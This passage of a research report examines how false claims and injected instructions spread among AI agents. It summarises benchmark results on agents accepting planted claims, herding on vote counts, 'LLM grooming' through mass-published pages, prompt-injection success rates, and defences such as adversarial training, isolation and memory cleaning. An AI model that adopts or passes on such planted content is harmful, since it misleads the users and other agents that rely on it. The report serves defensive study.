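| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
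| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model, but it still accepted about a third of the claims. In *Mind Viruses*, the older Sonnet 4.6 had completely resisted the self-spreading action texts. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that resistance to suspicious requests doesn't carry over to false information.

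The test was hard, however. The researchers had checked that none of the 1,618 original web pages mentioned the invented things, so an agent that searched for a claim found articles supporting it and nothing that directly contradicted it. Accepting a plausible claim on that evidence isn't unreasonable. Accepting an impossible one is harder to excuse, and the Qwen models did so 82% of the time, compared with 98% for the most plausible claims. They accepted fewer claims in mathematics (72%) than in commerce (98%).

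Much of this spread probably came directly from the promoter. Every honest agent could find the promoter's first article by searching, regardless of the agent's position in the network. For most models, the shape of the network had little effect on how many agents eventually accepted a claim. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing. Increasing the number of promoters from one to five raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%.

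To test whether acceptance would persist, the researchers silenced the promoter after the fifth round and let the honest agents continue. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Keeping the promoter active would have added at most 2.6 points. The test used only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Silencing the promoter did little while its articles remained online, but the test doesn't show what would happen if a moderator removed them too.

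The researchers also tested four defences. A reminder to think independently and weigh the evidence only reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labelling the original web pages as official left it at 83.4%. The warning in *Mind Viruses* was much more effective, but it described a pattern that agents could recognise from the text alone, whereas an agent told to weigh the evidence needs evidence against a claim to reject it.

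Corrections supplied that evidence and worked better. After the promoter stopped, articles refuting the claim cut acceptance to 57.1%. A correction sent to every honest agent cut it to 27.8%, perhaps because agents received it without having to search for it. Even then, all five honest agents accepted 10.9% of the claims.

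## What do social bots, recommender systems and search engines show?

Automated accounts posted on Twitter, and software ranked what people saw there, years before AI agents had feeds to read. Researchers have studied both for much longer than Moltbook. But most of their evidence is about people, who skim, lose interest and like to agree with their friends, so some of it may not apply to agents.

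### Bots and misleading articles on Twitter

A social bot is a software-run account that passes for a person's. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) looked for bots among Twitter accounts that shared links to 120 websites known for false or misleading stories. These sites published about 390,000 articles between May 2016 and March 2017, and 13.6 million tweets linked to those articles.

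The researchers used Botometer, a program from their own laboratory that scores an account between 0 and 1 on features such as how often it tweets. They used a score of 0.5 to separate bots from humans. In a random sample of accounts that had shared the articles, Botometer labelled 6% as bots, and these accounts posted 31% of the tweets. The average "bot" therefore tweeted such links about seven times as often as the average "human".

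Likely bots made up a larger share of the accounts that shared a viral story in its first few seconds than of those that shared it later. Shao and colleagues suggest that this early sharing exposes many people to the story and so helps it go viral. People retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted each other.

This evidence is about people and, if the bot labels are right, simple programs that post to them. It is observational, so the bots may have picked stories that would have spread anyway. A retweet also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* reports in its overview of other research that researchers generally agree bots influence online conversations, but that in some cases the effect appeared limited even where bots were clearly present.

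### Were the bots really bots?

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) argued that studies using Botometer had mostly counted people as bots. They inspected hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged and found no social bots.

They also ran Botometer on accounts that certainly belonged to people. In April 2018, it labelled 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later that figure was 0.4%, possibly because Botometer's developers had added those accounts to its training data. The tool still mislabelled 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed many bots, including 61% of those in one public collection.

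When bots are rare, even a modest error rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose 200 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a tool catches half of them but mislabels 10% of the people as bots. It flags 100 bots and 980 people, so about nine in ten flagged accounts belong to people. A researcher who trusts the tool will report that 10.8% of accounts are bots when the true figure is 2%.

Gallwitz and Kreil also object that the method is circular. To make as few mistakes as possible, a classifier should call an account a bot if

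P(bot) × P(x | bot) > P(human) × P(x | human)

where x is what the tool can observe about the account. The rule requires a value for P(bot), the share of accounts that are bots, but this is the number the researchers want to measure. Botometer's basic score assumed roughly 50%, and a more cautious version assumed 15%. Moving the dividing line has the same effect as changing that assumption. An earlier study had put the share of bots among the Twitter followers of German political parties at 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in May 2019 with the same dividing line, they got 51.8%. They then checked a sample of 109 of these accounts by hand.

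Shao and colleagues had tested whether Botometer gave accounts higher scores just for being active, and concluded that it didn't. Other researchers wrote the two studies that Gallwitz and Kreil examined in detail. Still, 6% is lower than most of the error rates Gallwitz and Kreil measured on known people, so a large share of the "bots" in the Twitter sample could have been human.

The study also found, without relying on Botometer, that the more popular a story was, the more its tweets came from a small number of accounts. A single account might post the same article hundreds or thousands of times. Whether a person or a program was posting makes little difference to the reader. Comments on Moltbook were similarly concentrated. Li's estimate of how many Moltbook accounts were autonomous shares Botometer's weakness, because it depends on where he drew the line between regular and irregular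 posting.

Language models have since made bots harder to detect. In mid-2023, Filippo Menczer of Indiana University, who worked on the Twitter study, and his colleagues found a network of over a thousand accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams, which they called fox8. In Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), Menczer explains that the operators had failed to filter out occasional posts in which ChatGPT refused a request and described itself as an AI language model. Botometer couldn't distinguish these accounts from human ones. The refusals are much better evidence than a Botometer score, so there is little doubt that fox8 used a language model. But researchers found the network through its operators' carelessness, so we can't infer from it how many careful operators they missed.

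### Which tactics work best in simulations?

Researchers can't ethically release bots into a real community to study their effects, so some have built simulations. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulates people and bots that post messages to their followers. At each step, one account either posts something new or reposts a message from its feed. Every message has a score for quality, such as truthfulness, and a score for appeal, which determines how likely others are to repost it. The two scores are equal for people's messages, while bots' messages have zero quality but can be very appealing.

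An account chooses which message in its feed to repost with probability proportional to each message's appeal. If a feed holds nine ordinary messages with an appeal of 0.5 and one bot message with an appeal of 1, the account reposts the bot's message with probability 1/(9 × 0.5 + 1), or 18%. Bots can raise this probability by making their messages more appealing (deception) or by getting more accounts to follow them, which puts more of their messages in each feed (infiltration).

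Infiltration did the most damage. The average quality of messages fell abruptly once people followed about 1% of the bots, and above that level the appeal of the bots' messages hardly mattered. The researchers also tried giving bots more followers among the most popular accounts. Compared with choosing followers at random, this did slightly more harm when infiltration was low and less harm when it was high. The popular accounts' feeds filled up with junk, while many less popular accounts followed no bots and saw less of it.

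That seems to conflict with the naming-game simulations by Passaro and colleagues, in which far fewer committed agents were needed if they held the best-connected positions. But everyone heard from those agents directly, whereas Lou and colleagues' bots relied on popular followers, who could still choose to repost something else.

In a later version, *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the model on a real follower network instead of an artificial one. Menczer also describes infiltration as by far the most effective tactic in a simulation of fake accounts targeting a community.

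These results come from models that represent people as very simple programs, and they are hard to check against reality. The model of Lou and colleagues can reproduce the observation that misleading stories and fact-checks are about equally popular, but only with suitable settings for infiltration and deception. It also reproduces how human sharing grew with bot sharing on Twitter, but that comparison relied on Botometer to tell bots from humans.

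Infiltration would probably matter less on a site like Moltbook, where agents can request the newest posts from all accounts. An attacker there doesn't need followers for agents to read its posts. In a company where assistants only open files from colleagues, getting into the network is most of the attacker's work.

### AI swarms and the sceptics

Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that language-model agents could run influence operations. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

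Here the agents write and the people read, the reverse of their roles on Moltbook. The researchers most fear a false consensus, in which thousands of seemingly independent accounts agree with each other and readers take the agreement as evidence. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that get the best response, faster than any team of people could.

Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and that earlier operations had little measurable effect. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this reflects the limits of running campaigns by hand, and that AI could remove those limits.

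Sceptics doubt that those limits were the problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* reviews elections around the world and finds that AI mattered much less than other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie. The general reasons it gives are that persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool, and that reaching them is hard when they already have far more to read than they want. The institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* adds that AI lowers the cost of producing misinformation but not of distributing it, and that distribution is the limiting factor.

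Neither piece replies to the swarm paper, which partly answers them both. A swarm that makes friends in a community gets its distribution from its followers. The fox8 accounts did something like this. They replied to and retweeted each other, which manipulated the platform's algorithm into showing their posts to more people, and they gained significant numbers of followers. But nobody has shown how many people they persuaded, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

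Whether swarms exist yet is also disputed. Menczer, one of the 22, wrote in February 2026 that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that the tactics were already in use. In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The two statements are compatible, because a network like fox8 can use AI for its posts while people still plan the campaign. Schroeder and colleagues expect such mixed operations to come first, with people providing local knowledge and judgement while AI produces the volume.

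For agent populations, the argument about distribution is the more useful side of the debate. A person who has had enough can close the app, but an agent on a heartbeat keeps downloading the list of posts and so stays exposed to them. Space on that list is still scarce, though, and some posts vanished from Moltbook's feed within seconds. Being able to produce text easily is therefore not enough to reach an audience there either.

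### How one early vote grows

Ranking software gives some posts more of that space than others. It shows popular posts to more readers, and some of those readers vote for them, which makes the posts more popular still. A small early lead can therefore decide which posts become the most popular.

The simplest model of this loop has two posts, A and B, that start with one vote each. Each new reader votes for one of them, choosing each post with a probability equal to its current share of the votes. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to end up anywhere from 0 to 100%, even though the posts are equally good. If A's author adds one vote at the start, when it is easiest to supply, A's expected share rises from 50% to 67%, and its chance of finishing ahead rises from 50% to 75%. The same extra vote has less effect later. If both posts already have ten votes, it raises A's chance of finishing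 ahead from 50% to only 59%.

Real readers also use their own judgement. Let q be the share that A would get if nobody saw the votes, x its current share, and s the weight that readers give to popularity. The chance that the next vote goes to A is then

(1 − s) × q + s × x

As long as s is below 1, A's share drifts back to q, so the group eventually corrects a lucky start. After n votes, the average gap between A's share and q is proportional to n^−(1−s), so the correction is slower when s is higher. If s is 0.5, the gap halves each time the number of votes quadruples. If s is 0.9, the number of votes must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap, so a group that relies this much on popularity may never correct itself in practice.

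Experiments with people show both effects. In 2013, Muchnik and colleagues found that a single arbitrary positive rating was enough to start herding, in which later readers follow earlier ones. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They divided visitors among nine separate copies of the site, or worlds. In eight, visitors saw how often others had downloaded each song. In the ninth they didn't, so its results measured the songs' own appeal.

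When people could see the download counts, the songs' success was more unequal. It was also harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed songs in order of popularity. But the better songs tended to recover. A later analysis compared the first and second halves of each world's downloads and found that the rankings moved closer to the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 worlds.

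### Music Lab with language-model agents

In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues at Cornell and Stanford repeated the experiment on agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They used 168,480 agents on 13 models, with one model in each population. The 48 songs were newly generated, so the models couldn't know them from training. Each agent had a persona with favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Every recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn.

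For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents, the agents saw the counts next to titles in random order, which the researchers called weak influence. In eight more worlds, the agents saw the counts next to titles sorted by count, which the researchers called strong influence.

The researchers measured how far the results in each world departed from the independent ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

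D = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is a song's share of recommendations in that world, q is its share when agents chose independently, and the sum covers all 48 songs. D is zero if the shares are identical. A song that rises from 10% to 40% adds 0.4 × log 4, or about 0.55.

Under weak influence, the agents diverged on average about nine times as much as the people in Music Lab, and under strong influence about four times as much. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged less than the rest, and under strong influence GPT-5 came close to the human level. The worst model, the small Gemma 3 4B, diverged more than eight times as much as people did. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a general test of ability tended to diverge less.

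The outcomes were also hard to predict. Two groups of agents on the same model gave each song almost exactly the same share without counts, but different worlds produced different winners once counts were shown. In models without reasoning, worlds differed on average by more than twice the human figure. Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents (about 4% of a world's population) predicted a song's later success better than its own appeal did on all 13 models.

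The agents differed most from people in whether the rankings later corrected themselves. Human rankings had done so in nearly every world. Among the agents, rankings moved towards the songs' own appeal in some worlds and away from it in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The better models herded less, but their rankings didn't reliably correct themselves either. Hashemi and colleagues caution that correction might still come in a longer run. In the simple model above, a high s would produce the same pattern.

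This is direct evidence about language-model agents, but not about an attack, because nobody planted votes. If the first 30 choices matter this much, an attacker who controls 30 accounts could probably have a large effect, but the experiment didn't measure how large. The comparison with people is also inexact, because Music Lab's visitors heard the songs and decided how many to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. When the researchers let agents pick up to 12, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained. An agent with no stake in a song also has little reason to trust its own taste over a visible count.

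*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) makes a more basic criticism of research on herding in language models. It examines an earlier experiment in which a single agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many others had chosen each option. The agent did not interact with other agents, and advanced models recognised the setup from classic psychology studies, which may have changed their answers. In a redesigned version, agents discussed the question around a table and had to infer what the others thought. Herding fell considerably and disappeared in some configurations.

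The first criticism doesn't apply to the Music Lab replication, where the counts came from other agents' actual choices. The second might apply, since the original experiment is famous and the agents could plainly see the counts. But forums display vote counts too, and if agents follow a number because it resembles an experiment they have read about, an attacker can exploit that just as well. The redesigned test is more relevant to agents that talk to each other, and it suggests that results about votes may overstate the pressure in a conversation.

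### False pages, search and the Pravda network

Ranking has a similar effect when an AI assistant searches the web, because the assistant can only use pages that the search returns. On October 20, 2026, a fake, probably AI-generated video with links to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that assistants from Google and Microsoft passed on the video's false claims. It argues that a chatbot gives a claim more credibility than any social media post could.

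The video was less than two weeks old when Brandt wrote, so the tools almost certainly found the claims by searching rather than in training. The case shows that one false story can reach several companies' assistants at once, and through them everyone who asks about the candidate. It doesn't show how often the assistants repeated it or whether any voters believed them.

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, may be an attempt to do this on purpose. Schroeder and colleagues (the *Science* paper) cite an analysis which found that the sites publish the same articles on hundreds of web addresses, are awkward to use and have few human visitors. This suggests that the sites are meant for the programs that collect text for language models. The researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming" and expect models to absorb the false stories when developers next train them.

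This is reasonable evidence of what the operators want, but it doesn't show that they succeed. A competing explanation is that chatbots repeat such articles mainly on questions that little else has been written about. In that case, the network can influence answers where there are few other sources, but can't overturn what a model would say about a well-covered subject.

A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an assistant reads three search results, as the agents in *False Belief Dissemination* did, and the search engine picks them at random from all pages on the subject.

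| Genuine pages | False pages | At least one result is false | All three are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 30% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 5 | 100% | 29% |
| 40 | 500 | over 99.9% | 79% |

The first two rows support the sceptical view. With the same five false pages, an assistant is about 400 times as likely to see only false pages when the subject is obscure as when it is well covered. The third row shows that mass-producing pages could work even on a well-covered subject, but only if the search engine counts 500 copies as 500 separate pages. An engine that filters out duplicates, or favours sites with a good reputation, would bring the result closer to the first row. Similarly, the copies' influence on training depends on how thoroughly developers remove duplicates from the text they collect.

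So the effect of the network depends a good deal on filtering that outsiders can't see. The Talarico video suggests that the gaps matter more than they may seem to, because every newly invented accusation is obscure at first. For a few hours or days, the only pages that mention the accusation may be the ones making it. *False Belief Dissemination* tested that situation, and even the most resistant model often accepted the false claim.

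### Which findings depend on human attention?

People pay most attention to the top of a list. In Music Lab, they preferred certain positions much more strongly than the agents did. When no counts were visible, most of the 13 models chose about equally often from all 48 positions. A high rank matters to people partly because they stop reading, whereas an agent usually processes the whole list it receives. For agents, it matters more where the software cuts the list off. If the list contains only the 15 newest posts, as on Moltbook, the agent doesn't see the sixteenth, but the fifteenth may do about as well as the first unless the agent knows that the order reflects popularity.

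Tactics that work through outrage, friendship or habit also depend on human readers. Schroeder and colleagues note that content tends to go viral when it triggers anger or group loyalty, and Menczer describes bots that win followers by chatting with sports fans about the latest game. There is little reason to expect the same topics to work on agents.

The effect of early votes carries over to AI agents, and the evidence so far suggests it is stronger in many models than in people. The effect of false agreement probably carries over too, since neither agents nor people can easily tell whether three websites have the same owner. People's different tastes and memories help them recover from a bad ranking. But thousands of agents running on one model would judge the ranked items in much the same way, and in most of the tested populations that judgement wasn't strong enough to outweigh the vote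 count.

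## Which defences reduce the spread, and what do they cost?

A defence can slow a spreading message at four points, because the reproduction number R depends on four things:

R = days kept × agents reached per day × chance of adoption × chance of passing on

Suppose an agent that passes a message on keeps it for four days and reaches five agents a day. If 20% of those agents adopt the message and 40% of adopters pass it on, R is 4 × 5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 1.6, and the message keeps spreading. Halving either exposure, to 2.5 agents a day, or transmission, to 20% of adopters, lowers R to 0.8, and the message dies out.

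The two defences still differ in how many agents the message influences, because some agents read the author's original. Suppose the original would reach 1,000 agents and 200 of them would adopt it. When R is below 1, the expected total number of adopters is the number of direct adopters divided by 1 − R.

| Defence | Direct adopters | R | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1.6 | Grows until new agents run out |
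| Halve exposure | 100 | 0.8 | 500 |
| Halve adoption | 100 | 0.8 | 500 |
| Halve passing on | 200 | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| Halve the time kept | 200 | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| Halve exposure and passing on | 100 | 0.4 | 167 |

Small reductions also add up. Two defences that each cut a different factor by a quarter bring R from 1.6 to 0.9.

### Reducing exposure

Moltbook's limit of one post every 30 minutes allows each account 48 posts a day. An owner with the average 88 accounts could publish 4,224 a day, or about three a minute, compared with an average of 9.4 a minute across the whole site in the spring. A limit per owner would be much stricter, but Moltbook would have to identify who owns each account. In early June, only about 7% of registered agents were human-verified. Blocking the rest would shut out honest owners as well as spammers.

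A forum can also hide vote counts for a post's first few hours, which would weaken the effect of early votes. In the Music Lab replication, groups of agents on the same model chose almost identically until they saw one another's votes. However, hiding the counts would also hide the downvotes that warned agents about the crudest attacks on Moltbook.

For shared memory, Lin and colleagues propose write authorization, in which the system confirms who wrote each entry and checks that they are allowed to add it. This may also block useful notes from outsiders, so the researchers recommend reporting how many legitimate entries the system accepts.

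The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. Moltbook's action against four very active accounts shows that a platform can silence a few such accounts, but it doesn't show how many agents changed their behaviour as a result.

### Training agents to resist

The best-documented way to reduce adoption is to train models on attacks. OpenAI built GPT-Red by training GPT-5.5 against a range of defending models. In each exercise, GPT-Red received a harmful goal, such as sending out private data, and one place to put its text, such as a search result or an email body. It tried a draft on the defender, read the response and revised. Automatic checks rejected attacks that changed anything a real attacker couldn't. GPT-Red earned a reward if its final text worked, and the defender earned one for ignoring the text and finishing its task.

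As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In early tests with only one defender, the attacking model often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders. The final run took about as much computing power as the same stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6.

Results on unfamiliar attacks were weaker than Sol's 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on kinds of task it had kept out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best one. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol resisted 91% of a set of known attacks on search and other tools, up from 42% for GPT-5.1.

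OpenAI says the training didn't affect the model's normal abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often. But OpenAI tested its own model, so independent tests are important.

### How Sol did in outside tests

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of its own Claude Opus 5 with Sol and GPT-5.5. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

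If attempts are independent, a 20% success rate within 15 attempts means about 1.5% per attempt, which is below the 3.77% that OpenAI reported for indirect attacks. The two companies therefore disagree more about whether Sol improved on GPT-5.5 than about how often it fails. Anthropic sells a competing model, so its test isn't neutral either.

Academic tests also gave mixed results. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested attacks with a fixed goal and attacks whose goal was close to the user's own task, such as producing a wrong answer. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against Terra, Sol's sister model, and then used it on Sol without further training.

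| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Success at the first attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *On Task, Off Track*, fixed goal | 0.8% | 2.3% (3 attempts) |
| *On Task, Off Track*, wrong answer | 13.7% | 32.4% (3 attempts) |
| *On Task, Off Track*, harmful result close to the task | 2.1% | 5.7% (3 attempts) |
| *Climbing the Hill*, attacker trained on Terra | 2.9% | 7.3% (10 attempts) |

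The last row probably understates the risk from a determined attacker. An earlier version of the attacking model succeeded against Terra at a similar rate, 6.1% within ten attempts, and further training raised that to 45.0%. The researchers couldn't afford to train against Sol.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) didn't include Sol, but it shows that injections work far more often when the attacker can revise them. The original injections worked on GPT-5.5 in 0.49% of tasks. When the attacker could revise each one over up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 65.23%. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 2.05% to 30.66%. This weakens OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack people wrote for the 2025 contest, because those attacks targeted older models and weren't revised for GPT-5.6.

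In the same benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.5 that only changed the agent's answer worked 81% of the time, while those that changed something in an application worked 29% of the time. Sol showed a similar gap between wrong answers and harmful results. Training seems to protect actions better than answers, which is a problem for populations of agents because one agent's answer is often the next agent's input.

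In training, GPT-Red's attacks could alter a single tool response or a few ordinary files, but not protected files such as AGENTS.md, an instruction file for programming agents. The training therefore did not cover ideas that an agent has already copied into its instruction file, or claims that several agents repeat.

### Stopping agents from passing a message on

One defence is to prevent any agent that reads outside content from writing freely to other agents. In the Northgate example, the research sub-agent could return only a price, a delivery date and a phone number for each printer. This would block the rival's false accusation, but it would also block a true warning about a dishonest firm.

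A system called CaMeL does this more flexibly. According to Lin and colleagues, it separates the data an agent reads from the part of the system that controls the agent's tools, and limits how far untrusted content can affect what the agent does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) measured how much CaMeL hinders multi-agent systems. The table shows the share of 112 industrial maintenance tasks that agents completed.

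| Model | No isolation | CaMeL on individual agents | CaMeL for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

GPT-5.5 lost eight percentage points, a small enough drop that chance could explain some of it. The other models lost between 20 and 38. On a second set of 97 tasks, GPT-5.5 fell further, from 86.6% to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 78.4% to 24.7%. Using a good model therefore reduces the loss from isolation but doesn't eliminate it.

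Requiring the owner's approval for changes to instruction files is less burdensome. In *Mind Viruses*, later agents passed an idea on in about 50% of attempts overall, but in only 17% when they had stored it outside their instruction file. If the approval requirement made all of them use other files and the 17% rate held, transmission would fall by two thirds, lowering an R of 1.6 to about 0.5. The true effect is probably smaller, because the agents that used other files may have been less persuaded by the idea to begin with.

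Approval takes up the owner's time. Someone with 88 agents that each ask once a day would probably stop reading the requests. Leaving decisions to the owner can also keep a hostile rule in place. In a test in *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 noticed a planted rule about a brand in its memory files and refused to act on it, but left the user to delete it, so the rule was still there in later sessions. Letting agents delete such rules would solve this, but an attacker could then try to persuade an agent to delete a useful rule.

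### Do mixed models slow a message down?

Suppose half the agents in the opening example switch to a second model, which adopts the message t times as often as the first. If agents on both models are equally likely to pass on what they adopt, R becomes

R = 1.6 × (1 + t)/2

The message dies out only if t, the second model's susceptibility relative to the first, is below 0.25. R falls to 0.8 if the second model is completely immune but rises to 2.4 if it is twice as susceptible as the first, so adding a weak model for variety can increase the spread.

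There is evidence for both high and low values of t. When OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. In the 2025 contest, attacks on a weak model failed against the most robust one, but attacks that broke the robust model often worked on the rest. Diversity therefore helps most against an attacker who tests on a weak model, and much less against one who tests on the strongest model or on several at once, as in *Agent Smith*.

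### Labels, expiry dates and review

Provenance labels, which record where a claim came from, help only if they stay attached when an agent summarises the claim. The designer's assistant would have treated the complaint about Northgate differently if the label "unknown forum user" had still been attached. Lin and colleagues describe a system that ties a record's authority to its confirmed origin, so a claim gains no authority when an agent summarises it or a trusted tool repeats it. This works only if the software labels the origin correctly.

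An agent also has to decide how much weight to give a label. In another study in the survey, plain false statements got past a content filter. Lowering the rank of records from untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but a strong penalty also excluded true records from those sources.

Labels also make it possible to delete everything an agent derived from a false record, though this can destroy a lot of good material. The survey describes a system called LinEra, which records every source an agent could see when it wrote a memory. Deleting a source makes all memories derived from it unreadable. The researchers tested this on ten long conversations by deleting 1% of the turns.

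| How the agent wrote its memories | Memories lost | Answer quality before | Answer quality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary per session | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Summaries of four turns each | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

Answer quality here is the F1 score, which measures how closely answers match the correct ones. If 1% of turns are deleted, a memory that draws on four turns has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.99^4) of including a deleted one, which is close to the measured loss. A summary of a whole session draws on many more turns and is removed if any of them is deleted. Short notes with few sources are therefore much easier to repair.

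Expiry dates need less record-keeping. Deleting notes after two days instead of four would halve R in the opening example, but it would delete useful notes too. In the Help Net Security interview, Habler recommends that organisations also scan memories when they move between agents and quickly quarantine any that attackers have corrupted.

Having a person check each memory before the agent can rely on it is the most thorough option and the slowest. Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory is quicker, but it loses useful notes made after that copy was saved, and it can't unsend an email the agent has already sent.

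### Simulating conversations to find infected memories

The methods above work on any stored text. Ma and colleagues developed a defence specifically against self-spreading images like the one in *Agent Smith*. It relies on the fact that an infected agent starts to give the same response whatever the conversation is about.

1. **Simulate.** Before talking to another agent, the agent holds practice conversations with itself. It plays four characters with different personalities, in two pairs. In each pair, one character chooses a topic, the software retrieves an image from the agent's album, and the two characters discuss it.
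2. **Diagnose.** The software measures how varied the retrieved images and the conversations are. For images it uses entropy, −Σ P log P, where P is the share of retrievals that returned a given image. If both pairs retrieve the same image, the entropy is 0. If they retrieve different ones, it is log 2, or about 0.69. The software treats the agent as infected only if both images and conversations vary less than a threshold set from healthy agents.
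3. **Clean.** If the practice conversations have changed sharply since the previous round, the infection is probably new, so the software deletes the latest image and chat record. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half and keeps splitting the suspicious parts until it has a group of at most three images, which it deletes.

The main tests used 128 agents for 64 rounds, with four agents infected at the start. Without a defence, the image eventually affected every agent. The defence limited the total ever infected to at most seven agents (5.47%), and in most tests the software removed the image before the first real conversation. The defence also stopped the spread on three other small models.

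In a separate test with 1,000 agents, the cleaning step removed 97.7% of the hostile images from agents' memories, but also 19.4% of the harmless ones. Healthy agents can lose memories too, because the diagnosis wrongly flagged up to 7% of healthy agents. If that rate applied independently in every round, nearly all agents would be wrongly flagged at least once over 64 rounds.

Practice conversations also take time. Using four characters took twice as long as using one, and using eight took four times as long. The defence found about 91% of infected agents with four characters and almost all of them with eight.

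Ma and colleagues compared this with an older approach, Cowpox, which releases a harmless image that spreads even more easily than the hostile one. By the time the harmless image overtakes the hostile one, most agents have usually been infected at least once. Agents also keep retrieving the harmless image, so their conversations become more alike.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully explored populations that exchange only text. A persuasive claim would be harder to detect by looking for repetition. An agent that wrongly believes Northgate keeps deposits will mention it only when someone asks about printers, and its other conversations will be as varied as before. The researchers argue that an attacker can't easily avoid detection because a message needs repetition to spread. That is a good argument for an image that must come up in every conversation, but a rumour can spread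 even if it comes up only occasionally.

### Watching the group

A filter that checks each message alone can miss this kind of rumour because no single message looks wrong. Lin and colleagues point out that many slightly biased memories can shift an agent's behaviour before any one of them triggers a filter. When an agent stores a message in one session and acts on it weeks later, a check on either session alone covers only half of the attack.

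An operator can look for signs of spread by logging which agent read what, who wrote it, and what the reader did next. Suppose that in one week, 30% of the agents that read a supplier review switched suppliers, compared with 3% of the agents that didn't read it. That difference is a good reason to check the review, even if it is polite and contains no instructions. It doesn't prove that the review caused the switches, because the agents that read it may already have been looking for a new supplier.

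If the log also records copies and summaries, the operator can follow a claim back through several agents to its first author. BlindGuard, a system in the survey, looks for unusual patterns in the network of messages and can flag previously unseen kinds of spread. Such logs are expensive to keep and contain the owners' private data, and on a public forum only the platform could compile them.

An operator could measure R before an attack by giving, say, 50 agents a harmless note with a unique phrase and counting the agents that repeat it. If those 50 pass it directly to 20 others, R is about 0.4 for that note. A hostile message might spread more or less easily, so the test is most useful for comparing one system before and after a change. Zenity Labs' harmless link similarly tested total reach, but it couldn't measure R.

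### What guidance asks of operators

Most published advice concerns what a single deceived agent can do. According to TechRepublic, OWASP warns of leaked data, unauthorised tool use and manipulated decisions, and says the damage depends largely on the agent's permissions. TechRepublic's own advice is to give agents only the access they need, check every tool call against the user's permissions, and require human approval for payments, use of login details, data exports, access changes and destructive actions.

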